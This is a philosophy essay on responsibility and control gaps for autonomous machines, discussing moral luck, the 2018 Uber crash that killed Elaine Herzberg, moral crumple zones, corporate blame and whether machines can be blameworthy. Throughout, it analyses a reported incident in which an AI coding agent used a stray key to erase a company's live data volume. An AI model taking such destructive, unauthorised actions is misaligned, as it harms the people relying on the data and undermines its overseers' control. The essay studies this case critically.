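In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps, but that control is often missing. They think the debate has focused on the wrong problem. In a later article, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that an agent has a *control gap* when it has less control over its actions than it morally ought to have or imitate. A person has the right kind of control if they can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine that can't do this should at least behave as if it could, for example by stopping before it deletes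 something that might belong to someone else.

On one account, a person or machine has enough control when the danger it poses to others is acceptable. A drunk driver has a control gap because alcohol has weakened their judgment and reactions so much that the danger is unacceptable. A sober driver also poses some danger, but an acceptable amount. We forgive some human flaws because we can't remove them, so the acceptable level may be lower for machines than for people.

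The people who can close a control gap are often not the people closest to the harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what an organisation or machine does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who make it possible. They imagine a factory where the safety officers fail to install crucial protections, and a machine breaks down and injures a worker. The people running the factory floor were involved, but they have an excuse because the protections weren't their job. The safety officers are indirectly to blame, even if none of them was there. A fully autonomous car has no operators, so any blame for a crash goes to its enablers.

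Enablers can reduce the danger by improving the machine's judgment, giving a human supervisor real power to intervene, adding physical or technical barriers, or restricting where the machine may be used. For example, a rule that keeps drones away from built-up areas closes a control gap without changing the drone.

Looking for control gaps has a practical advantage over asking who is responsible for a harm, because a gap can be found before anyone gets hurt. The day before the deletion, PocketOS's agent could already reach a key that could erase everything. Someone looking for control gaps could have found the problem then, before there was any data loss to assign responsibility for.

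But finding a control gap doesn't establish that anyone is blameworthy. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that if a machine has one, its enablers must have failed in their duty to prevent it. This seems too strong, because engineers might run every test anyone knew how to run and still release a machine that is more dangerous than it should be. The machine would then have too little control, but the engineers would have a good excuse. Matthias would say much the same about this case, but he would call it a responsibility gap.

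Michael Robillard gives a different argument for blaming the people behind the machine. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he claims that an autonomous weapon is either a human institution in physical form or a genuine agent. If it is an institution, the harm it does is an ordinary problem of many people acting together, as when a badly run ministry does harm. If it is a genuine agent, it can bear responsibility and may have rights or interests of its own. Robillard thinks it is incoherent to say that a weapon makes real decisions but isn't responsible for them.

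Young children make real decisions but aren't responsible for all of them, so making a decision isn't enough to make someone responsible for it. Sparrow placed robot weapons in the same middle range between tools and responsible adults. But it doesn't follow that nobody is to blame for the harm such weapons cause. When a four-year-old empties a neighbour's fish tank, we can ask who was supposed to be watching the child, and we can ask the same when an AI agent deletes the records in a database.

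Several people may then share the blame. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener even describes this as an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

### Is blame for the risk enough?

Defenders of the gap can accept all this and still object that it leaves a shortfall in blame. If an engineer cut a corner and an agent later caused a death, blaming the engineer for cutting the corner does not seem to include blame for the death. The handbook chapter offers some support for this objection. It compares a soldier who kills a terror suspect with a pistol to one who orders a drone to fire at the suspect but kills someone else because a defect made the drone misidentify the target. Most people would say the second soldier is less responsible, since part of the decision rested on information from the machine.

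This problem is much older than AI. Suppose two people get equally drunk at the same party and drive home along the same road. A pedestrian steps out in front of one of them and dies. The other gets home safely. People blame the driver who killed someone much more, and the law usually punishes that driver much more severely. Yet the only difference between them is that a pedestrian happened to be in one driver's way. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams introduced the term *moral luck* in the 1970s for cases where someone's moral standing seems to depend on things they didn't control.

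One response is to accept that luck affects blame. On this view, the driver who killed someone deserves more blame than the other driver because only the first is to blame for a death. If that is true of drivers, it should also be true of people who take unjustified risks with AI. The engineer would then be to blame for the death as well as for cutting the corner, which would answer the objection that the engineer is to blame only for cutting the corner.

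Another response is to deny that luck affects how much blame people deserve. On this view, both drivers deserve the same blame because they showed the same disregard for other people. We may react differently because a death draws attention to a fault that would otherwise go unnoticed, or because the driver who killed no one has no victim to resent them. The engineer likewise deserves blame only for cutting the corner, so no blame is missing.

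Michael Zimmerman defends a position between these two: the driver who killed someone is to blame *for more things* than the other driver, but isn't *more to blame*. This fits our reactions fairly well. The dead pedestrian's family has something to hold against the first driver that nobody has against the second, even if the two are equally careless drivers.

So the objection that blame for risk-taking is too small has trouble whichever view of luck is right. It does point to a real difference, since a person who kills deliberately deserves more blame than a drunk driver who kills someone, and luck can't make up that difference. If an AI agent does something that would be murder or sabotage in a human being, the people behind it will usually deserve much less blame than a murderer or saboteur would, but they also did something much less bad.

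Luck matters less for large firms than for their customers. Whether one drunk driver kills someone on a given night is largely a matter of chance, but a taxi company that sent out thousands of drunk drivers every night would almost certainly cause deaths. Likewise, a firm that runs an agent a million times is almost certain to have an incident. If it took an unjustified risk, it can't claim that it was merely unlucky when somebody got hurt. The owner of a small company who left a key in the wrong file might reasonably feel unlucky, since many others have done the same without losing anything.

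Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel much worse than a bystander would, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Williams called this feeling *agent-regret*. An engineer who took every reasonable precaution might feel it about a death their system caused. The feeling would be fitting, even though it would not be fitting for anyone else to resent the engineer.

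### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road. The car was a Volvo that a division of Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver at the wheel, to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

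| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down toward the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The label switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software calculates that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
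| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The driving system disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors worked, but the software mishandled their data. Each time it changed Herzberg's label, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was moving across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian because its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

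Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the safety driver to deal with real emergencies. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow the car gently, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

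Vasquez had looked down toward the console for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the touchscreen operators used to record events, but the NTSB concluded that her own phone had distracted her. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

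The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs. By law, the NTSB identifies causes and does not assign blame.

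Prosecutors never charged Uber, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. The original charge carried at least a year in prison, and under the plea deal her offence would become a misdemeanor if she completed her probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

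Homicide concerns a death and endangerment concerns exposing someone to danger, so the change of charge happens to match the distinction between a result and a risk. But a plea deal is a compromise, so we can't infer from it which description of her fault was correct.

Löhr writes that many philosophers saw the crash as an example of a responsibility gap. He adds that people widely agree that neither the driver nor Uber could have anticipated it and avoided it in an obvious way. The NTSB's findings suggest otherwise. Vasquez could have watched the road. Uber could have allowed for people who cross outside crosswalks, sounded an alert when the delay began, and monitored its drivers more closely. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available again, changed its software to keep the record of an object's movements, and let the car brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable.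 These later fixes show that precautions were possible, though they don't prove that anyone had been negligent.

The argument about foreseeable risk applies to Vasquez's inattention too. Nobody at Uber could have known that she would look down at that moment, but someone who designs a test around constant human attention can foresee that it will sometimes fail. Human drivers were Uber's main protection against a system that it expected to make mistakes. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and she had completed the same route in self-driving mode 73 times.

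### Blaming the nearest person

According to the handbook chapter, the most obvious culprit in a self-driving car crash is the car's occupant, who knew about the danger and chose to use the car anyway. The Uber case shows why it is risky to settle on that answer. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, warned of this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), published before prosecutors charged Vasquez. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

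One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. Misled by their instruments, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and paid much less attention to the design of the control room, or to the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

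Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, when he should have lowered it to recover from a stall. The wings eventually met the oncoming air at such an extreme angle that the computer treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the problem, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

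The people nearest an accident don't always become crumple zones. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Technicians had delivered the doses, but the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She also suggests it was because the technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, except when patients complained of pain. People are most likely to blame the wrong person just after a shocking accident, when they know who was present but not yet how the system worked.

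In Tempe, viewers saw footage of Vasquez looking down and then gasping within days of the crash. The local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. The first official report describing what the software had done came out after two months, and the final one after more than a year.

Still, Vasquez isn't a pure example of a crumple zone. Elish's pilots and plant operators were trying to deal with an emergency they didn't understand. Vasquez had one main task and enough control to do it, and by the NTSB's account she was looking at her phone. Resentment toward her seems fitting. But her fault isn't the whole explanation, and it doesn't cancel anyone else's. A company that gives someone a job people are known to do badly has little standing to blame the failure entirely on that person.

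Much the same goes for the people who said that the PocketOS deletion was entirely Crane's fault. He was the nearest human, and he may have been careless with a key. But Cursor knew more than he did about how often its agent ignored instructions, and only Railway could decide whether to let a single command erase a volume.

Critics of the gap can therefore usually find someone who took a risk they shouldn't have taken, but it is harder to be sure that this is the right person to blame, or the only one. The NTSB determined precisely when Vasquez looked away from the road. But its findings about Uber concern procedures, oversight and a poor safety culture, and don't identify a particular engineer or manager who deserved the blame.

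## Blaming the company, or accepting responsibility in advance

The NTSB's criticisms of Uber describe a badly run company more than a careless person. Many people would have contributed to its failings, and perhaps none of them did anything very wrong. Some philosophers would therefore blame Uber itself. Others suggest that someone could agree in advance to bear responsibility for whatever a machine does.

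### When a company counts as an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed an influential account of how a group can be an agent. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defines an agent as something that has beliefs and goals, and acts on its goals in light of its beliefs. He accepts that we can interpret even a thermostat this way. A company is a more sophisticated agent, since it gathers information, sets targets and changes its plans. A crowd of pedestrians is not an agent, and if an unforeseeable surge of foot traffic causes a stampede and nobody behaved badly, he thinks there is no responsibility to assign.

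To be held responsible, an agent must also be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and be guided by those judgments. It needs reasonable access to the relevant information and control over what it chooses. List thinks companies can meet these conditions if they have the right procedures, such as a safety review that can stop a launch.

Anthony Quinton objected that talk of what a group believes or wants is only a metaphor for what its members believe or want. List replies that social scientists can't do without such talk. Economists explain a firm's behavior by its goals and beliefs, much as physicists explain motion by forces, and the success of these explanations is a reason to think that the goals, beliefs and forces are real. *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) proposes a stricter test, under which we should attribute a mind to a group only if we can't explain its behavior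 through its members. List and Pettit's best evidence that a group's view can differ from its members' views comes from voting.

### A release that most directors oppose

Suppose three directors have to decide whether their company should release an AI agent. They agree that the company should release it if it has passed its tests and has adequate safeguards, and otherwise not, but they disagree about the facts.

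| | Tests passed? | Safeguards adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Cruz | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company can't adopt all three majority views, because the first two imply that it should release the agent. If the directors vote on the two requirements and let those votes decide the release, the company releases an agent that two of the three directors wanted to hold back. If they vote only on the release, the company holds the agent back but can't say which requirement the agent failed, because for each requirement, a majority thinks the agent met it.

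List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, cites mathematical results that generalise the problem. To keep its views consistent, a group may have to stop basing its view on each question solely on what its members think about that question. Its views still depend on theirs, but less directly. So "the company judged that the agent was ready" can't always mean "most directors judged that it was ready".

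If there were a third requirement, such as a warning to users, every director might oppose the release, each for a different reason, even though a majority said yes to each requirement. List describes the same pattern in a court of three judges. Somebody in a boardroom would probably notice it. But in a large firm, three committees might each approve one requirement in different weeks, and nobody would have to say whether the product should be released.

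Now suppose that the agent had passed its tests but its safeguards were inadequate, and it harms someone. Ahmed and Cruz misjudged the safeguards. If they were careless about it, they deserve some blame, although Cruz opposed the release. Baker judged both questions correctly. Baker could have blocked the release by answering "no" about the tests, but that would have meant recording an answer Baker believed was false. (Asking for a direct vote on the release would have been a better way to stop it.)

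If all three directors were careful and honest, the example shows that the company's decision differed from what most of them wanted, but not that the company is blameworthy. A company can make a reasonable mistake, just as a person can. To blame the company, we need to find something wrong with how it made its decisions.

### Faults in the organisation

Pettit's ferry disaster is a more promising example, because the sloppiness ran through the whole company. Pettit thinks people in such a company may have good excuses. According to *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* (2018), he mentions members who are blamelessly ignorant of the harm, reasonably believe they can't make a difference, or are under pressure to act.

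An AI company could fail in a similar way. One team might know that its agent will use any key it finds, while another knows that customers often leave powerful keys in old files. Neither team knows enough to see the danger, but the company could have discovered it by getting them to talk. The company therefore had reasonable access to information that no employee had. If it never set up a way to combine what its teams knew because that would have delayed a launch, it seems negligent.

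*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that responsibility gaps come from the way organisations delegate work across layers rather than from complexity, and that the remedy is to give each layer definite responsibilities. Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein argued in 2025 that language models worsen the old problem of tracing responsibility through organisations, because so many people and systems at different levels affect one another.

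List accepts that individuals can be responsible for the parts they play in carrying out a company's decisions, authorising them or designing its structure, but he sees no reason to expect their responsibility to add up to the company's. A faulty organisation may not have a single designer to blame, because its procedures may have grown up over decades under managers who each made a small, defensible change.

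He compares the members of a group to the muscles and brain regions that contribute to a person's action without being its agents. The comparison is imperfect because employees, unlike muscles, can refuse to take part. It still explains how the company can be the agent of an act to which its employees only contributed, though some of them may deserve blame for their contributions.

List also warns that a company doesn't deserve the rest of the blame for a harm just because individuals sometimes deserve regrettably little. There may be less blame to assign than people want. We have to show that the company was at fault, and it has the same excuses as anyone else. If an agent fails in a way that even a well-organised company couldn't have foreseen, the company isn't to blame either.

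The worse a company's organisation is, the weaker the case for treating it as a moral agent, so a firm with no procedure for noticing danger might escape blame on the ground that it can't make moral judgments. List proposes a licensing scheme in which powerful organisations would have to show that they meet the conditions for responsibility before they could operate in high-stakes settings. If the ferry company couldn't meet those conditions, it should not have been allowed to run ferries.

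We also have to pick out the right organisation. De Haan (2023) argues in *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* that a group has moral duties only if it controls how its own goals change and no other agent can arbitrarily interfere with that control. A subsidiary might fail this test if its parent company can rewrite its targets at will. The parent would then be the better candidate for blame, even if all the engineers work for the subsidiary.

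### Does closing the gap require a dictator?

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved that a group's decision procedure can avoid both gaps in responsibility and fragmented responsibility only if it is a dictatorship, in which one member determines the decision. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes the result. It applies to procedures like the directors' vote, in which people judge separate questions at the same time and the answers determine the decision. Such a procedure has a gap if it can produce an outcome for which no member is responsible. Responsibility is *fragmented* if different members are responsible for different aspects of the outcome, as when one answers for the tests and another for the safeguards.

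For a company, this would mean letting the chief executive decide alone. Everyone would then know whom to hold responsible, but the company would lose the benefit of other people's judgment and might well do more harm.

The result is less worrying for blame than it sounds. In this setting a single voter can hardly ever guarantee that the group avoids an outcome. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) explains that Braham and van Hees therefore ask whether a member failed to take the most effective action against it. By that standard Baker seems partly responsible for the release, because a false answer about the tests would have done more to prevent it, but few of us would blame Baker for telling the truth. Fragmentation isn't much of a problem for blame either. The victims can resent one person for careless testing and another for ignoring the safeguards, and both complaints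 can be fully accurate.

Jiang and Naumov point out that the result covers only certain kinds of voting, and that people can often close a gap by deciding in a fixed order, each knowing what earlier people chose. But this doesn't always work. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses and the state executes an innocent prisoner. The governor couldn't overrule the board, and the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused. If people are responsible only for outcomes they had a guaranteed way to prevent, neither the board nor the governor is responsible for the execution.

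Jiang and Naumov add a further level, which they call second-order responsibility. If the board had supported clemency, the governor could have saved the prisoner and would have been responsible for refusing. The board is therefore responsible for the fact that no one is responsible. They prove that when a fixed number of people each act once, in order, and the outcome is one they should have avoided, somebody is always responsible at some level. In their example of an academic conference, a reviewer who ignores a paper is responsible, but if nobody assigned the paper to a reviewer, the chair is. Similarly, an executive who never put anyone in charge of an agent's safeguards may be responsible for the fact that no one answers for them.

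That idea is useful, but the board seems more directly responsible for the execution than it suggests, because refusing clemency was enough to send the prisoner to death. List discusses a criterion that fits this judgment better, under which a person contributes to an outcome if their action was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for it. The criterion also works for lopsided votes. If nine directors unanimously approve a reckless release, no single director could have changed the result, but each vote was a necessary part of some bare majority that was enough to approve it. All nine can deserve blame if they knew what they were doing.

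### Resenting something that feels nothing

Even if a company is an agent and has done wrong, resenting it may seem strange, because it can't feel guilty about the people it injured. *Find the Gap* (2024) argues that our responsibility practices depend on this kind of vulnerability. Machines lack the experiences it requires, and large organisations often shield their human members from the people they harm, so an engineer may never have to face a victim's anger.

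Rosen holds that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. If so, resentment of a company is always partly mistaken. On Graham's account, which leaves out this thought, such resentment can be accurate, for instance when a company hid a danger from its customers to protect its sales.

Graham's account seems more plausible. A customer who resents a company for ignoring warnings is usually complaining about how it treated people, and the complaint can be accurate whether or not the company has feelings. Strawson's test also supports treating companies differently from storms. You can quarrel with a company, because it can give reasons, admit they were bad and change its policy. It does this through people, but they speak and act for the company, and its commitments usually remain after they leave.

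Punishing a company is harder than blaming it. List suggests fines and restrictions on a company's operations, and compares the restrictions to taking away a person's liberty. But shareholders bear the cost of a fine, and employees who did nothing wrong may lose their jobs. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, observes that people are generally dissatisfied when only companies are punished. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted to see individual bankers and chief executives suffer. This doesn't show that companies can't be blameworthy, because the public may have thought, correctly, that particular bankers were also to blame.

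### The blank check

Even if neither a person nor a company was at fault, one might try to arrange for someone to be responsible. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system can make moral judgments or someone has agreed to take on liability for it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (2022), a reply to List, says that requiring AI to make moral judgments is too onerous. It also argues that agreements to transfer liability can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only if they rely on norms of group responsibility that we already have independent reason to accept.

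Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, want an agreement to settle who is responsible, not only who pays. They accept Sparrow's claim that someone must be responsible for everything done in war, but they think he overlooked what they call "blank check" responsibility. A person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does, even if the agreement were that person's only connection to the robot's actions. In return, the person would enjoy the prestige of the office.

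Imagine that a general signs such an agreement. Other officers choose the weapon, test it and send it into battle, where it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The general had no say in any of this. The families of the dead may feel that the general is the right person to resent, since the general agreed to take responsibility. But if resenting someone involves thinking that they showed too little regard for the victims, the families are mistaken, because signing the agreement didn't change how the general regarded the victims.

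A loan guarantee works similarly. If you guarantee a friend's loan and the friend stops paying, you owe the bank the money. The bank can reasonably demand it, and can resent you if you refuse, but your friend is still the one who defaulted. Likewise, the general may owe the families an explanation, an apology on behalf of the army and help in getting compensation. If the general then refuses, the families' resentment is accurate, because the general has broken a promise.

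Signing could make the general blameworthy for the bombing in two ways. The agreement might give the general the power to inspect the weapon or forbid its use, and the general could then deserve blame for using that power badly. Or the general might have signed without asking how often the weapon attacks the wrong people, which would be reckless because the signature allowed the army to use it. In both cases, the blame is fitting because of an ordinary fault, not because the general promised to accept responsibility.

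Champagne and Tonkens might reply that responsibility is partly a human creation, so a society could decide that the holder of a certain office is to blame. This reply is more convincing for sanctions than for resentment. Someone who freely takes a well-paid post, knowing they could be dismissed after an accident, can hardly complain that the dismissal is unfair. But it could be fair to dismiss them even if nobody had reason to resent them. A company could also pay someone junior to accept responsibility by contract, which would create a moral crumple zone.

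### The Yamashita trial

Armies already hold commanders responsible for some crimes they didn't order. Danaher considers whether a similar rule of *command responsibility* could apply to senior managers at companies that release autonomous robots. Supporters expect the rule to give managers a reason to delay dangerous products and add safeguards such as kill switches. They also think it would make blaming managers more appropriate, because managers would know the rule in advance.

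The prosecution of Tomoyuki Yamashita after the Second World War shows how such a rule can go wrong. Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines, where his troops committed war crimes. His communications had broken down, and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. The court convicted him anyway, and he was executed. Danaher notes that many people think the verdict violated retributive justice, and that later versions of the doctrine have been less strict.

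If Yamashita neither knew about the crimes nor could have found out, his rank alone doesn't make blame fitting. If he could have kept better control of his troops and didn't try, blame may be fitting, but for his own failure as a commander. The same two cases arise for managers. A strict rule would punish some who did everything they could, while a more relaxed rule would spare them but, as Danaher points out, might again leave no one to blame.

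Fair warning gives managers a chance to leave the business and makes it easier to justify imposing costs on those who stay, as vicarious liability imposes them on employers. But it doesn't remove this difficulty, since a clear rule doesn't mean that a manager who took every reasonable precaution showed disregard for anyone.

Danaher raises two more practical worries. A strict rule could slow the development of machines that save lives, such as safer cars. A rule for commanders would also be hard to apply to AI projects that come from loose networks of contributors in different countries, with no clear hierarchy.

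### Taking responsibility after the harm

Unlike a blank check, Kiener's proposal lets someone take responsibility after a harm has occurred. According to *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024), Kiener is concerned with responsibility as answerability, which he understands as an obligation to explain and justify conduct. This is a more modest aim than making someone a target of resentment, and easier to achieve. People can create obligations for themselves by making promises, so they could plausibly also commit themselves to answering for a harm.

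But not everyone can usefully take responsibility. If a stranger had announced that they took responsibility for the PocketOS deletion, Crane would have gained nothing, because the stranger couldn't explain why one command erased the volume or prevent it from happening again. Railway could do both, and the steps it took would have been valuable whether or not anyone there deserved blame.

Trystan Goetze argues that some people ought to take responsibility, whether or not they want to, because people who build computer systems are *morally entangled* with them, somewhat as parents are with their children. A parent whose child breaks a neighbor's window should normally apologise and offer to pay, even if no sensible parent could have prevented it. Engineers may have a similar duty toward people their systems harm, even when the harm isn't their fault.

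The analogy with a parent supports a duty to apologise and repair the damage, but it doesn't show that blame for the original harm is fitting. We expect the parent to apologise because of their relationship to the child, even when we agree that they did nothing wrong. The duty matches the agent-regret that Williams thought a blameless lorry driver should feel.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) applies a related idea to medicine, using Danaher's term *responsibilization* for accepting the responsibility that a gap leaves open. In one of its cases, a radiologist defers to an AI system whose reasoning no one can follow. The approach is to ask people to take the responsibility on themselves, rather than to try to prove that the radiologist was responsible all along.

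*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) reports a stronger view that responsibility gaps arise only if designers let them, so designers should proactively take responsibility for what they create. This may be right about the duties to explain and remedy a system's failures, which designers can accept before anything goes wrong. But if a radiologist misses a tumour, then explains the mistake, apologises and helps arrange treatment, the patient may still want to know whether anyone was careless, and the radiologist can't answer that question by offering to take the blame.

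## Whether a machine can deserve resentment

The machine is the remaining candidate for blame. The argument for a responsibility gap depends on the machine being blameless, which few philosophers dispute. Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady describe a near consensus that machines can't be moral agents (Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*). Resentment of the PocketOS agent is fitting only if the agent really showed too little regard for the people whose data it deleted. Whether blaming machines would do any good and how many people see minds in them are separate questions.

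### Exempt like a small child?

According to the reply that Crane published, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which is something like an excuse. A human contractor might say the same, and the client could answer that the contractor should have checked. But only someone who is otherwise open to resentment needs an excuse, and the agent may be exempt from resentment altogether.

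In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon (2022) argues that AI systems are exempt from resentment. He imagines that his phone reports an error just as he is about to buy discounted running shoes. He has reason to be frustrated, but the kind of anger that seeks revenge doesn't fit a phone. He thinks the same is true of AI systems, because they aren't responsible in any of Shoemaker's three senses. Nothing is attributable to them, because they care about nothing and any values they reflect come from their designers. They aren't answerable, because they can explain how they reached an output but can't justify it. And they aren't accountable, because they can't weigh other people's interests or see a harm from the victim's side.

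Tollon's examples included self-driving cars and Netflix recommendations. Current agents, by contrast, routinely write justifications and can describe a harm in great detail from the victim's side. Along with a technical explanation, the PocketOS reply included an admission that the agent should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. Producing such words may not amount to making a judgment or having regard for someone, but anyone who wants to exempt these agents from resentment now has to argue for that.

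A small child is also a poor comparison, because a three-year-old can feel hurt and sorry but doesn't yet understand what other people may demand. An AI agent can state the demand, list the exceptions and apply it to a new case, though perhaps without feeling anything. In this respect it is more like a psychopath, who may know the rules and not care about them. Shoemaker observes that our attitudes to psychopaths are mixed. We may think resentment is out of place, because they can't appreciate why their act was wrong, and still feel contempt for their character. If machines are similar, they may be open to blame in the form of contempt but not resentment.

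### A taxi that wants only profit

Hannah Altehenger, Leonhard Menges and Peter Schulte defend a view of this kind in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. On a dark, narrow lane he finds a man lying in the road. Travis can't drive around him, stopping would take time, and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. They also imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi that has learned to maximize profit and does the same thing after the same calculation. If Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to the man's life, Tesber seems blameworthy for the same reason.

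One might answer that a machine is indifferent only in a metaphorical sense. To meet this objection they use a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who explain caring about something as having an *intrinsic desire* for it, which means wanting it for its own sake. On this theory, people are blameworthy for what they do out of an intrinsic desire for something bad, or because they lack an intrinsic desire for something good. The argument about Tesber has four steps:

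1. Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
2. It has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
3. It ran the man over because it lacked that desire.
4. So it is blameworthy for running him over.

Whether Tesber can have desires depends on what desires are. On the most common theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about, and Tesber is disposed to do whatever it calculates will raise profit. Other philosophers hold that a desire is a state with the function of causing such behavior. A designer can give a state this function, as can evolution or learning.

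Arpaly and Schroeder tie desire to learning. On their theory, Louis wants people to smile at him because his brain treats smiles as rewards. When he makes the right step while dancing with Ella, she smiles, which makes him more likely to respond in the same way next time. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, also strengthens whatever behavior led to a reward. Only theories that define desire by feelings of pleasure seem to rule out Tesber having desires, and Altehenger and colleagues think it is an open question whether a machine could have such feelings.

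Step 3 needs care, because countless things are absent whenever anything happens, and not all of them explain it. A lack of rain can explain a failed harvest because it might easily have rained. But we can't explain the failed harvest by saying that aliens didn't grant eternal life to everything on Earth, even though that would have saved the crops. Similarly, Tesber's programmers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, which would have made it stop. A toddler couldn't easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so the theory doesn't blame toddlers for lacking it.

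Altehenger and colleagues argue only for attributability. They think it is fitting to judge Tesber ruthless and to disapprove of what it did, but they don't claim that it deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. The blame they defend doesn't include resentment. This limit makes their claim much easier to accept, but it means they haven't shown that a machine can deserve resentment in Strawson's sense.

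The argument may still prove too much, because it would also make Matthias's lift blameworthy for leaving an executive stranded. The lift had no desire to avoid stranding people, and its programmers could easily have added a penalty for doing so, yet hardly anyone would call it callous. One could repair the argument by requiring that a machine be able to represent whatever it disregards. Tesber meets this requirement because it detects a man in the road, but the lift might not, since it might register only calls and floors. An agent built on a language model would probably meet it, since it can describe the people its actions might affect.

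The reply about toddlers is harder to repair. It implies that the easier it would have been to program a machine differently, the stronger the case for blaming the machine, but that sounds more like a reason to blame the programmer. It might also imply that a psychopath whose indifference had a fixed biological cause is not blameworthy, although Altehenger and colleagues cite philosophers who think psychopaths are blameworthy in this sense.

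### What the PocketOS agent disregarded

On this theory, the PocketOS agent is blameworthy if it deleted the volume because it cared too little about the people who relied on the data. We would think a contractor was careless with other people's property if they used a stray key to erase something without checking what it was. But if the agent represented the volume as holding only test data, it might have deleted the volume because of this mistake and not because it lacked concern.

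The agent's reply can't settle which explanation is right, because the agent generated it after the deletion and it may not describe what led to it. Running the same agent many times in a copy of PocketOS's system, with one detail changed, would be more informative. If the agent stopped whenever a label showed that the volume held live customer data, the original deletion was probably a mistake about the facts. If it read the label and went ahead anyway, that would be much better evidence of disregard. Investigators can't repeat the same situation with a human contractor in this way, so in this respect it may be easier to investigate a machine's quality of will than a person's.

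It is also unclear what we would be blaming. Many customers used Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor had added its own instructions and tools, and the run at PocketOS was one of a great many. Suppose the same model, in another company's product, asks permission before deleting anything. The carelessness would then belong to the combination of model and product, which people at Cursor put together.

### Can something that feels nothing care?

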